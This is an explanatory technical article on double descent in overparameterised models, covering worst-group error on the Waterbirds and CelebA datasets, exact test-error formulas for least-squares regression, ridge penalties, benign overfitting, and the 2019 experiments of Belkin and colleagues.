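# Double descent, overparameterised neural networks and error across groups

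## Overparameterised models, interpolation and error by group

Double descent is a pattern in how a machine-learning model's error on new data changes as the model grows. The error first falls, then rises to a peak at roughly the size where the model can just fit all of its training examples, and then falls again. Physicists studying simple neural networks found the essentials of this curve in the 1990s, but it drew wide attention only after *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) named it and showed it in several kinds of model.

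Most research on double descent tracks the error averaged over all the test data. This average can fall while the model gets worse on some small part of the data, such as photographs of blond men or of ducks on land.

### Training error, test error and capacity

A supervised model learns from n examples, each pairing an input x, such as a photograph of a bird, with a label y, such as the type of bird. Training adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine how it turns an input into a prediction. The aim is a small loss, which is a measure of how wrong a prediction is. A common loss for numerical predictions is the squared difference between prediction and label. The simplest loss for categories is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

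Training error is the average loss on the examples used in training. Test error is the expected loss on new examples from the same source, and researchers estimate it on held-out data. Users care about test error, but the training procedure can use only the training examples.

Capacity is the range of functions a model can represent. Belkin and colleagues equate it with the number of parameters, a convenient choice that later critics disputed. Researchers usually vary a neural network's capacity by changing its width, the number of units in each layer. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) does this with ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier. Its successive blocks of layers have k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the image), and the paper varies k, which is 64 in the standard network. Doubling k roughly quadruples the number of parameters,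 because the weights connect each layer's filters to the next layer's.

### The bias-variance decomposition

Suppose that labels follow y = f(x) + ε, where f is the true relationship and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². Imagine running the same training procedure on many independent training sets S, which gives a different predictor f̂(x; S) each time. The expected squared error at a point x then splits into three parts:

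$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f(x;S))^2\big]=\underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}_S\hat f(x;S)-f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S\big(\hat f(x;S)-\mathbb{E}_S\hat f(x;S)\big)^2}_{\text{variance}}+\sigma^2$$

Bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. The noise term σ² would remain even if we knew f exactly.

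An invented example shows how this produces a U-shaped error curve. The true value at x is 10 and the noise variance is 1. A very small model predicts 7 on average, with variance 1, so its expected error is 9 + 1 + 1 = 11. A medium model predicts 9 on average, with variance 3, for an error of 5. A larger one is right on average but has variance 12, for an error of 13. Statisticians long assumed that, in general, bias falls and variance rises with capacity, so the best model lies in between. Belkin and colleagues cite a standard textbook's conclusion that a model with zero training error has overfitted and will typically predict poorly.

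That conclusion does not follow from the decomposition, which is an identity that holds at every model size and does not require variance to keep rising. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) attributes double descent largely to the variance term, which can grow sharply around the size where the model just fits its data and shrink again beyond it. In the invented example, a far larger model might predict 9.8 on average with variance 2, giving an error of about 3, lower than the medium model's.

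### Interpolation, label noise and the three regions of the curve

A model interpolates when it fits its training set with zero, or nearly zero, training error. The interpolation threshold is the point at which it can just do so, and an overparameterised model has more capacity than it needs to interpolate. As a rough guide, Belkin and colleagues expect a network with a single output to need at least as many parameters as there are training examples, and a network that sorts inputs into K classes to need K times as many. Whether a network is overparameterised therefore depends on the dataset, and the same network can be far past the threshold on a few thousand images and well short of it on a million. A network that has not yet fitted its data may also reach the threshold with longer training.

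Label noise means training labels that are wrong. Some datasets contain it by accident, and experimenters often add it on purpose. For a noise level p, Nakkiran and colleagues keep each training example's correct label with probability 1 − p and otherwise replace it with a random incorrect one. The labels then stay fixed throughout training. At p = 0.15, about 150 labels in a set of 1,000 are wrong, and a model that interpolates the set gives the wrong answer on all of those examples.

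Below the interpolation threshold, a model cannot fit all the training data. Extra capacity first lowers test error, because the model captures more of the real structure, and then raises it as the model starts to fit noise, producing the classical U-shaped curve.

Test error peaks near the interpolation threshold. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest informally that effectively only one setting of a model this size fits the training data, so forcing it to fit a few wrong labels ruins its predictions elsewhere. The peak is most pronounced when the labels are noisy. Without label noise it sometimes flattens into a plateau, although they also found peaks with clean labels.

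Above the interpolation threshold, many parameter settings fit the training data perfectly, and test error depends on which one training finds. In linear regression, this is usually the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest weights. Belkin and colleagues argue that a larger model can represent more functions that fit the data perfectly, and so can include a smoother one. In their experiments, test error in the second descent typically fell below the lowest point of the U-shaped curve before the threshold.

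Huang and Deng (2027), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, report that researchers can characterise the double descent peak rigorously in linear regression and a few related models, where it comes from diverging variance. They find that deep nonlinear networks still lack a complete theory.

### Groups and worst-group error

A group is a subset of the data, here usually the set of examples that share both a label y and some other attribute a. With two labels and two values of the attribute there are four groups. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, define the worst-group error of a model w as the highest error in any group g:

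$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}}(w)=\max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y\mid g}\big[\ell_{0\text{-}1}(w;(x,y))\big]$$

Here ℓ₀₋₁ is the zero-one loss, so the expression inside the maximum is simply the fraction of group g that the model gets wrong. Average error uses the same fractions but weights each one by the group's share of the data, p_g:

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{avg}}(w)=\sum_{g} p_g\,\mathrm{Err}_g(w)$$

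Since no term in this sum is negative, a group's error can be as high as the average error divided by the group's share of the data. If a group makes up 5% of the data and the average error is 5%, the model could be wrong on every member of the group.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 examples, 950 from a majority group and 50 from a minority group. Classifier A misclassifies 10 majority examples and 40 minority examples, so its average accuracy is 95% but its error rate on the minority group is 80%. Classifier B has an error rate of 8% in both groups, so its average accuracy is 92%. A has the higher average accuracy, but B has a much lower worst-group error.

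In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a standard image network to recognise blond hair. Its accuracy was 94.8% on average but only 41.1% on the group it classified least accurately.

Failures of this sort often come from spurious features. A core feature determines the label, while a spurious feature matches the label in most of the training data without determining it. In Zhao's toy model, the label always equals the sign of the core feature, and the spurious feature agrees with the label with a probability that depends on where the data come from. If the spurious feature and the label agree 95% of the time in training, a classifier that uses only the spurious feature has an average accuracy of 95%, but its accuracy is 100% where the two agree and 0% where they disagree. Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Mind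 the GAP* that researchers have found diagnoses in chest X-ray data correlated with the patient's age, the scanning position and even the font of the text on the image.

### The Waterbirds and CelebA datasets

Waterbirds is one of two image datasets that recur throughout this literature. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The label is waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl) or landbird (every other species). The spurious attribute is the background, which is either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they placed 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

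CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to classify whether the person is blond, and the spurious attribute is gender. The imbalance was already in the photographs and was not designed. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) reports that women make up over 94% of the blond training images. The table shows Rudner and colleagues' group counts and the shares calculated from them.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
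|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
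| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

Waterbirds and CelebA allow different shortcuts. On Waterbirds, a classifier that looks only at the background gets 95% of the training set right. On CelebA, gender alone is a poor guide to hair colour, because most women in the dataset are not blond either. But a classifier that labels every woman's hair correctly and every man as non-blond is right on more than 99% of the training images and wrong on every blond man.

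The test sets also differ. The Waterbirds test set shows each type of bird equally often on land and on water, so even the rare combinations have hundreds of images. Researchers therefore compute "average accuracy" on Waterbirds by weighting the accuracy on each of the four groups by its share of the training set. CelebA's test set keeps roughly the natural proportions and contains only 180 blond men. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error on 180 images is about 3.7 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between two models on this group could easily be due to chance.

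Both datasets remain in use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy on both and on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. The correction is especially important because a few wrong labels are a sizeable fraction of a group of 56.

### Three training objectives

Write L̂_g(w) for the average training loss in group g, p̂_g for that group's share of the training set, and ℓ for the loss used in training (usually a smooth stand-in for the zero-one loss). Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard method, minimises the average loss over all n training examples:

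$$\hat R_{\mathrm{ERM}}(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(w;(x_i,y_i))=\sum_g \hat p_g\,\hat L_g(w)$$

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by one over its group's share. The shares cancel, and every group counts equally:

$$\hat R_{\mathrm{rw}}(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell(w;(x_i,y_i))=\sum_g \hat L_g(w)$$

On Waterbirds this gives a photograph of a waterbird on land about 62 times the weight of a landbird on land. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) goes further and minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

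$$\hat R_{\mathrm{DRO}}(w)=\max_g\ \hat L_g(w)$$

Reweighting and group DRO both require someone to label the group of each training example, though not of the examples the model meets later.

A model that interpolates has a loss close to zero on every training example, so the average, the equally weighted sum and the maximum are all close to zero too, and the model is near the optimum of all three formulas. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues pointed this out in 2019. Their hair-colour network classified 99.9% of its worst group correctly in training, so it did poorly on new examples from that group almost entirely because it failed to generalise.

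### Two kinds of shift

Worst-group error also matters for deployed models, because the data they are used on rarely match the training set. Under subpopulation shift, the distribution within each group stays the same but the groups' proportions change. In the notation of Rudner and colleagues, the training data follow a mixture Σ α_g P_g and the test data a mixture Σ β_g P_g. A model's error on the test mixture is Σ β_g Err_g, which never exceeds its worst-group error and equals it when all the test data come from the worst group. If classifier A from the earlier example is used where the minority group makes up half the data, its error rises from 5% to about 40%, while classifier B's stays at 8%.

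Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the rule that links inputs to labels stays fixed. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner that makes images of the same diseases look different. Group errors measured on the old data do not bound the error on the new data, because the new inputs may lie in regions the training data never covered. Zhao notes that, without further assumptions, no method that learns only from the old data can guarantee low error in such regions.

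In practice, both the proportions of the groups and the data within each group can change. In a 2025 paper on hierarchical ambiguity sets, most of the existing methods tested had lower worst-group accuracy when the mix of species inside Waterbirds' smallest group changed. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower bound on overall accuracy when only the proportions of the groups change, but not when the data within a group changes.

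The average error in a double-descent curve depends very little on small groups. If a larger model's error on blond men rose from 30% to 60%, its average error on CelebA would increase by only about a quarter of a percentage point, and a slight improvement on everyone else would more than cancel that. So average error can show a second descent whether the worst group's error falls, stays the same or rises.

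## Least-squares regression, where the peak can be calculated

In linear regression, a short calculation gives the whole double descent curve and separates the effects that raise the error near the interpolation threshold from those that lower it past the threshold.

### The model and the minimum-norm solution

Suppose each input consists of D numbers, called features, which are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise:

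$$y=\sum_{j=1}^{D}\beta_j x_j+\varepsilon,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)=\sigma^2$$

The sum of the squared true weights, ‖β‖², is the total signal, meaning the part of the labels' variance that the features account for. The modeller has n training examples but uses only p of the D features, so p is the size of the model. The data matrix X has one row per example and one column per feature used, and y is the list of labels. The modeller looks for weights b that make the predictions Xb close to y.

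With fewer features than examples, an exact fit is normally impossible, and ordinary least squares picks the one b that minimises the squared error ‖y − Xb‖². With at least as many features as examples, an exact fit exists, so the interpolation threshold is at p = n. Beyond it infinitely many weight vectors fit the data, and the standard choice is the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest squared length:

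$$\hat b = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}y$$

If the only training example has features (1, 2) and label 5, any weights with b₁ + 2b₂ = 5 fit it, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2), whose squared lengths are 25, 10 and 5. The shortest solution is (1, 2), which points in the same direction as the example.

Gradient descent reaches this solution without any instruction to keep the weights small. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give the short proof. Each step changes the weights by

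$$b \leftarrow b + t\,X^\top(y-Xb)$$

where t is a sufficiently small step size. Multiplying any vector by X^⊤ produces a weighted sum of the training inputs. Weights that start at zero therefore always remain a weighted sum of the training inputs, and only one interpolating solution has that form, the minimum-norm one. In the example, with t = 0.1, the weights move from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) and then to (0.75, 1.5), halving the distance to (1, 2) each time.

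The solution gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. From (2, −1), it ends at (3, 1), because no step changes the part of the weights perpendicular to the training example. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, state the general rule that, with a squared loss and equal step sizes for all weights, training ends at the interpolating solution closest to where it began.

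### The exact test error

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, calculated the expected test error for every n and p, extending a 1983 result of Breiman and Freedman that stopped at p = n. Their formula uses S, the signal in the p features the model uses, and τ², the noise variance plus the signal in the features it omits. Independent omitted features act exactly like noise, so τ² is the effective noise level.

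$$\mathbb{E}[\text{test error}]=\begin{cases}\tau^2\left(1+\dfrac{p}{n-p-1}\right) & p\le n-2\\[2mm] \infty & n-1\le p\le n+1\\[1mm] S\left(1-\dfrac{n}{p}\right)+\tau^2\left(1+\dfrac{n}{p-n-1}\right) & p\ge n+2\end{cases}$$

The fractions p/(n − p − 1) and n/(p − n − 1) measure how much of τ² ends up in the fitted weights. The term S(1 − n/p), which is the signal that the model fails to learn, appears only beyond the threshold. Beyond the threshold, n examples provide information about the true weights in only n of the p directions, and the minimum-norm solution sets the weights to zero in the others. A random set of n directions captures a fraction n/p of the signal on average.

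As a worked example, let n = 100, D = 1,000, the total signal be 1 and the noise variance be 0.01. All the features are equally useful, so each carries a signal of 0.001 and it doesn't matter which ones the model uses.

| Features used (p) | Noise the model faces (τ²) | Multiplier on τ² | Signal not learned | Expected test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 2.02 | 0 | 1.94 |
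| 90 | 0.92 | 11.00 | 0 | 10.12 |
| 99 to 101 | 0.91 | infinite | 0 | infinite |
| 110 | 0.90 | 12.11 | 0.01 | 10.91 |
| 200 | 0.81 | 2.01 | 0.10 | 1.73 |
| 500 | 0.51 | 1.25 | 0.40 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.11 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

A model that always predicted zero would have an error of 1.01. Least squares with 90 features has ten times that error. Beyond the threshold, the error falls as features are added, dropping below 1.01 at 556 features and reaching its lowest value with all 1,000. Belkin, Hsu and Xu prove that the largest model is best in this setting whenever the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds D/(D − n − 1). Here that bound is 1.11 and the ratio is 100.

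Even the best model's error is only 10% below that of predicting zero, because 100 examples cannot determine 1,000 equally important weights.

The infinite values are averages over all possible training sets. Each training set gives a finite error, but some give errors so large that the average is infinite.

### Large samples and other kinds of feature

Hastie and colleagues do not need normally distributed features. They let n and p grow together with a fixed ratio γ = p/n and require only that the features be independent, with equal variance and not too many extreme values. If the model uses every feature that matters, the error, leaving out the noise in the new label itself, approaches

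$$R(\gamma)=\begin{cases}\sigma^2\,\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \gamma<1\\[2mm] \|\beta\|^2\left(1-\dfrac1\gamma\right)+\sigma^2\,\dfrac{1}{\gamma-1} & \gamma>1\end{cases}$$

For a model that omits features, the approximation uses S in place of ‖β‖² and τ² in place of σ², and adds the omitted signal. With the noise in the new label included, this gives 9.2 at p = 90 in the worked example, where the exact value is 10.12. The two agree to three decimal places at p = 1,000. The approximation is worst near the peak, where replacing n − p − 1 with n − p noticeably changes the result.

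In this second formula, the error is always lowest below the interpolation threshold. Each increase in γ spreads the same signal over more features, and as γ grows without limit the error approaches that of predicting zero. In the table, by contrast, the signal is always spread over 1,000 features, and extra size helps because a larger model omits fewer of them.

Independent normal features are a strong idealisation. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) also proves double descent for them, but treats them as white noise with little practical use in modern machine learning. But the peak does not depend on them. Hastie and colleagues obtained the same limits for certain features that a random one-layer neural network computes from its input, and *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression* (2020) studies the peak for more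 general features.

### Small singular values cause the peak

The singular values of the data matrix explain the multiplier in the table. Any matrix X splits into components, each with a direction v in the space of weights, a direction u in the space of training examples, and a singular value s that measures how strongly the data vary along v. The least-squares solution, in its minimum-norm form if p > n, is

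$$\hat b=\sum_i \frac{u_i^\top y}{s_i}\,v_i$$

Least squares divides each component of the labels by its singular value s. In directions where the data barely vary, s is small, so a little noise in the labels becomes a large error in the weights. On average, label noise with variance τ² adds τ² times the sum of 1/s² to the test error.

For random data, the singular values lie roughly between |√n − √p| and √n + √p. With n = 100, the smallest is about 6.8 at p = 10, 0.5 at p = 90 and 21.6 at p = 1,000. The corresponding values of 1/s² are about 0.02, 3.8 and 0.002. The largest 1/s² is therefore small when the matrix is much taller than wide or much wider than tall, and large when it is nearly square.

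For example, if two training examples have features (1, 1) and (1, 1.1) and the true weights are (1, 1), the correct labels are 2 and 2.1. If the second label is wrongly recorded as 2.2, the only weights that fit both examples exactly are (0, 2), a distance of 1.4 from the true weights. The shift is large because the two examples are nearly identical. Adding a third feature, equal to 1 in the first example and −1 in the second, makes the examples clearly different, and the same label error then moves the minimum-norm weights by only 0.06.

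In the table, almost all of the noise amplified at the peak is signal from omitted features. At p = 90, these features account for 0.91 of the 0.92 in noise before amplification, and the expected error would still be 10.01 with clean labels. Label noise is therefore not necessary for a peak in this model, provided the model omits something that affects the labels.

Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, found the same behaviour in real data. They reconstructed weekly maps of sea surface temperature, each with 44,219 points, from the readings of up to 200 sensors. Their method fitted 100 typical temperature patterns to the readings, so the sensors acted as training examples and the patterns as features. They tried all 16 combinations of two ways to place sensors, noisy or exact readings, maps with or without detail beyond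 the 100 patterns, and fitting with or without a penalty on large weights.

Without the penalty, the error usually peaked at about 100 sensors, and sometimes earlier, if there was measurement noise or detail outside the 100 patterns. With neither, 100 sensors were enough for a perfect reconstruction. The penalty removed the peak in every case.

### The first descent needs the useful features early

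The table has no first descent. The error is 1.01 with no features and rises from there. Belkin, Hsu and Xu call this first descent degenerate. In their formula, adding a feature below the threshold lowers the expected error only if that feature accounts for more than a fraction 1/(n − p − 1) of τ². For the first feature in the example, this is 1/99 of 1.01, or about 0.0102. Each feature accounts for only 0.001, about a tenth of that, and the requirement becomes stricter as p approaches n.

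Suppose instead that the features differ in usefulness, with squared weights proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and that the model uses the most useful ones first. The first feature then carries 61% of the signal. For the same n, D, total signal and noise, the formula gives an error of 0.41 with one feature, 0.07 with ten, and a minimum of 0.041 with 38. The error then rises to the peak at p = 100, falls to about 0.25 at p = 115, and climbs again to 0.91 at p = 1,000, more than twenty times the minimum. Belkin, Hsu and Xu use the term "prescient" for a model whose features are chosen with advance knowledge of which ones matter. For such a model, the classical advice to stop well before p = n is right.

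Many problems lie between these extremes. Hastie and colleagues let the share of the signal that the model omits fall as (1 + γ)^(−a), so a larger a puts more of the signal in the early features. Below the threshold, least squares can beat predicting zero only if a exceeds 1 + σ²/‖β‖². With a signal ‖β‖² of 5 and a noise variance σ² of 1, that limit is 1.2. At a = 1.5, their formula gives a small first descent, from 5 to about 4.93 near γ = 0.1, and a second descent to about 4.33 near γ = 3.5.

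In another of their models, the error falls steadily towards its lowest value as the model grows beyond the threshold. In this model, a few hidden variables determine the label and every feature is a noisy measurement of them, so adding features averages out the measurement noise.

### A tuned ridge penalty removes the peak

Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖b‖² to the squared error. Its effect on the solution is to replace the factor 1/s by s/(s² + λ), which stays small when s is close to zero. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, derived the best penalty for independent normal features:

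$$\lambda^*=\frac{p\,\tau^2}{S}$$

At p = 90 in the worked example, this penalty is 920. It reduces the factor for a singular value of 0.5 from 2 to about 0.0005, while the factor for the largest singular value (about 19.5) falls only from 0.051 to 0.015.

With this penalty, the large-sample formula of Hastie and colleagues gives a test error of 1.009 at p = 10, 1.002 at p = 90, 1.000 at p = 110, 0.963 at p = 500 and 0.911 at p = 1,000. The peak is gone, and the error falls slowly as p grows. The penalty makes almost no difference at p = 1,000, so in this example it helps mainly near the threshold.

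Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues proved two general results for independent normal features. With the best penalty, more training examples never increase the expected error. A larger model never increases it either, if the model sees the input through a random projection of the chosen size. The proof about examples rests on the fact that adding a row to a matrix never reduces any of its singular values. At the best penalty, the expected error is

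$$\tau^2+\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{\tau^2}{s_i^2+\lambda^*}$$

and every term in the sum shrinks as s grows. Both results hold for every sample size, without a large-sample approximation.

The guarantee does not hold for all data. The same paper gives a counterexample with two features, one clean and one very noisy, that share a single penalty. In it, 98% of examples have a fixed label of 1, and the other 2% have a label of +20 or −20 at random. Even with the best penalty for each sample size, the expected error rises from below 8.157 with one example to above 8.179 with two.

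Unequal feature variances can also produce more than one peak. In a simulation with 30 features, 15 of which had ten times the variance of the rest, the error of unpenalised regression peaked near 15 examples and again near 30. The best ridge penalty removed both peaks, and the authors conjectured that it always does so for normally distributed data. Tuning the penalty also largely removed the peak in a small convolutional network, where the best penalty varied with the network's size.

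In practice nobody knows τ² or S, so users must estimate the best penalty. The usual method is leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits the model n times, each time holding out one example and testing on it. Hastie and colleagues proved that, with independent features and large samples, a penalty chosen this way does as well as the best one.

### When fitting noise does little harm

Unlike a ridge model, a minimum-norm model beyond the threshold fits every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) showed in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* that such a model can still predict new data from the same distribution almost as well as possible, depending on how the variance of the inputs is divided among directions. They call this benign overfitting.

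Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions (here λ does not stand for the ridge penalty). Let V_k be the total variance in the directions after the first k. Two effective ranks count how many directions share this remaining variance more or less equally:

$$r_k=\frac{V_k}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{V_k^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2+\lambda_{k+2}^2+\cdots}$$

Let k\* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. When k\* is well below n, the error that the label noise adds is, up to constant factors,

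$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

The k\* high-variance directions add about as much error as an ordinary regression with k\* features. The remaining directions absorb the noise, and the noise adds less error when there are more of them. The model can also learn the signal only if r₀, the total variance divided by the largest variance, is small compared with n.

For example, a regression might have 100 training examples, five directions with variance 1 that determine the label, and 100,000 irrelevant directions with variance 0.0001 each. Then k\*/n is 0.05 and n/R is 0.001, so fitting the noise exactly does little harm. Together, the irrelevant directions act like a ridge penalty of about 10, which shrinks the weights on the five useful directions by about 9%. A new input has only a tiny component along each irrelevant direction, so the noise fitted there barely affects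 its prediction.

The largest model in the earlier table meets only half of these conditions. Its 1,000 equal directions spread the label noise so thinly that it adds only about 0.001 to the error through the weights. But they spread the signal just as thinly, and the model misses 90% of it.

Benign overfitting therefore requires a particular structure in the inputs. Bartlett and colleagues found that, for a fixed distribution with infinitely many directions, it occurs only if the variances decrease at a rate barely fast enough for their sum to be finite. It occurs much more easily with a large but finite number of directions, for instance when a little equal noise in every direction is added to a few strong ones.

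The condition also depends on which solution training finds. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) recovers the criteria of Bartlett and colleagues for the usual solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights. But for the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, it finds that overfitting can be benign for normally distributed data and harmful for other data, or the reverse.

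### What the linear model leaves out

The link to neural networks comes from an approximation. If training moves a network's weights only slightly from their starting values θ₀, then

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0)$$

This is linear regression with one feature per parameter, and the features are the gradients at the start of training. Misiakiewicz and Montanari describe conditions under which the approximation holds throughout training and on new inputs. Very wide networks can meet these conditions with a suitable initialisation. Even then, the results above do not necessarily apply. Bartlett and colleagues note that the gradient features violate the independence assumption in their theorem.

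The regression model's more serious omission is feature learning. Its features are fixed before training, and a larger model has more of them. Ordinary training changes a network's hidden layers, and so its features, while the network fits the labels. Hastie and colleagues warn that learning the features could significantly alter how an interpolating model behaves, and Zhao makes a similar point about theorems for networks whose features barely change.

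A network can fail to learn when its weights barely move during training. Misiakiewicz and Montanari give the example of labels that depend on the input through a single direction, and this failure is one reason to study networks that learn their features. In the regression setting, the prescient model has the corresponding advantage because it is given the useful features before it is fitted to any data.

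*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) plots double descent curves for a linear model and a ResNet-18, and argues that the same explanation applies to both. Each of the linear model's weakly informative features is the label plus independent noise, so every added feature helps average out the noise. The similar curves show that double descent does not require a deep network, but not that a ResNet's error falls for the same reason.

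## The 2019 experiments of Belkin and colleagues, and the dispute over measuring complexity

Before 2019, few researchers studied both halves of the double descent curve. Statisticians mostly used a small, fixed set of features or heavily smoothed flexible methods, so their models rarely interpolated. Neural-network practitioners made their networks large enough to reach zero training loss, and these networks often still predicted new data accurately. Belkin and colleagues plotted both kinds of model against the number of parameters, joining the two halves into a single curve.

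They also suggested why so few people had seen the whole curve. The peak covers a narrow range of model sizes, so someone who tries only a few can miss it. Regularisation lowers the peak, and so does early stopping, the common practice of ending training once the error on held-out data stops improving.

### Earlier sightings

The peak had been observed before 2019. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to a 1989 experiment by Vallet and colleagues, who used minimum-norm regression as a classifier on artificial data. They varied the number of training examples rather than the size of the model, but the peak depends on the ratio of the two. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved, for very large models in particular settings, that the minimum-norm solution improves as soon as this ratio moves away from one in either direction. In 2000 Duin published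 curves on real data that look much like the 2019 ones. Loog and colleagues add that some methods have no peak. A linear support vector machine, which maximises the gap between two classes, behaved monotonically in the same experiments.

Belkin and colleagues cited several predecessors in neural networks, including the 1996 paper *Dynamics of Training*, in which Bos and Opper studied a single-layer linear network learning from examples supplied by a "teacher" network. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, used a similar setup to work out how the peak develops during training. In a linear network, each singular value s of the data matrix contributes a separate amount of error from label noise. After training for a time t, that amount is proportional to

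$$\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\left(1-e^{-s^2t/\tau}\right)^2$$

where τ sets the speed of learning. For s = 0.1 this eventually reaches 100σ², but at t = 10τ it is still only about 0.9σ². The directions that do the most damage are also the slowest to learn, so stopping early avoids most of the peak.

Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, compared the threshold to jamming, the point at which a pile of grains becomes so dense that the grains can no longer avoid touching. In their analogy, each training example is a constraint, and a network that is too small cannot satisfy all of them. They trained networks with five hidden layers to tell odd from even digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. As the networks grew, the test error fell, rose to a sharp cusp at the size where the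 network could just fit the data, and then slowly declined, but early stopping removed the cusp.

### Random Fourier features

Belkin and colleagues went further than these studies by showing the same curve in several unrelated types of model. Their clearest case was random Fourier features, a random-features model in which each feature is a wave across the input space:

$$h(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{N}a_k\,e^{i\langle v_k,x\rangle}$$

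Each vector v_k is random and fixed, and sets the direction and frequency of one wave. Training chooses only the coefficients a_k, so this is the linear regression of the previous section with random waves as features. Past the threshold, the researchers again took the minimum-norm solution.

Belkin and colleagues trained models on 10,000 MNIST images and varied the number of features, N. The test error followed a U-shaped curve and then peaked at N = 10,000, where the model had no predictive ability as a classifier. With more features, its accuracy improved dramatically and passed the best result achieved with fewer than 10,000. The size of the coefficients also peaked at N = 10,000 and then shrank. As N grows without limit, the model approaches a kernel machine, which finds the smoothest interpolating function directly. This kernel machine performed better than the models at every finite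 N they tested. The same pattern appeared on two other image datasets, a speech dataset, and a collection of newsgroup posts.

To illustrate their argument that larger models can find smoother fits, Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points on a line with random features of another type. With 40 features the fitted curve has a (rescaled) coefficient norm of about 695, and with 4,000 features about 159, and the second curve is visibly smoother. They also prove a bound for labels without noise. If the true function h\* and an interpolating function h both belong to the kernel machine's function space, then with high probability they differ at every point by less than

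$$A\,e^{-B(n/\log n)^{1/d}}\left(\|h^*\|+\|h\|\right)$$

where d is the number of input dimensions and A and B are constants. An interpolating function with a smaller norm therefore has a better guarantee. The guarantee is weak for images, however. MNIST has 784 pixels, and for n = 10,000 the term (n/log n)^(1/d) is about 1.01, so collecting more data barely tightens the bound. The theorem gives a reason to prefer small norms but does not predict the size of the second descent.

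In *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026) calculated the whole error curve for a simpler version of the model, in which both the waves and the observations are drawn at random from a fixed list of D. In the limit of large D, the error is infinite at p = n and falls steadily beyond it. Their formulas imply that the largest model is best whenever the noise is weaker than the signal, and that no model of any size beats predicting zero when the noise is stronger.

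### Two-layer networks, forests and boosting

In a two-layer neural network, training also adjusts the first layer. Belkin and colleagues trained such networks on 4,000 MNIST images and varied the number of hidden units, H. With 784 inputs and ten outputs, a network has 795H + 10 parameters. Test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, the number of examples times the number of classes, or only about 50 hidden units.

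The result of training a small network depends heavily on its starting weights, so below the threshold the researchers started each network from the trained weights of the next smaller one. Above it, they used fresh random weights. They trained networks below the threshold with a shrinking step size, stopping once a network classified every training image correctly, and trained larger ones with a fixed step size for 6,000 passes through the data. When they repeated the MNIST experiment with random starting weights at every size, the results varied much more, but they report that double descent was "still clearly discernible".

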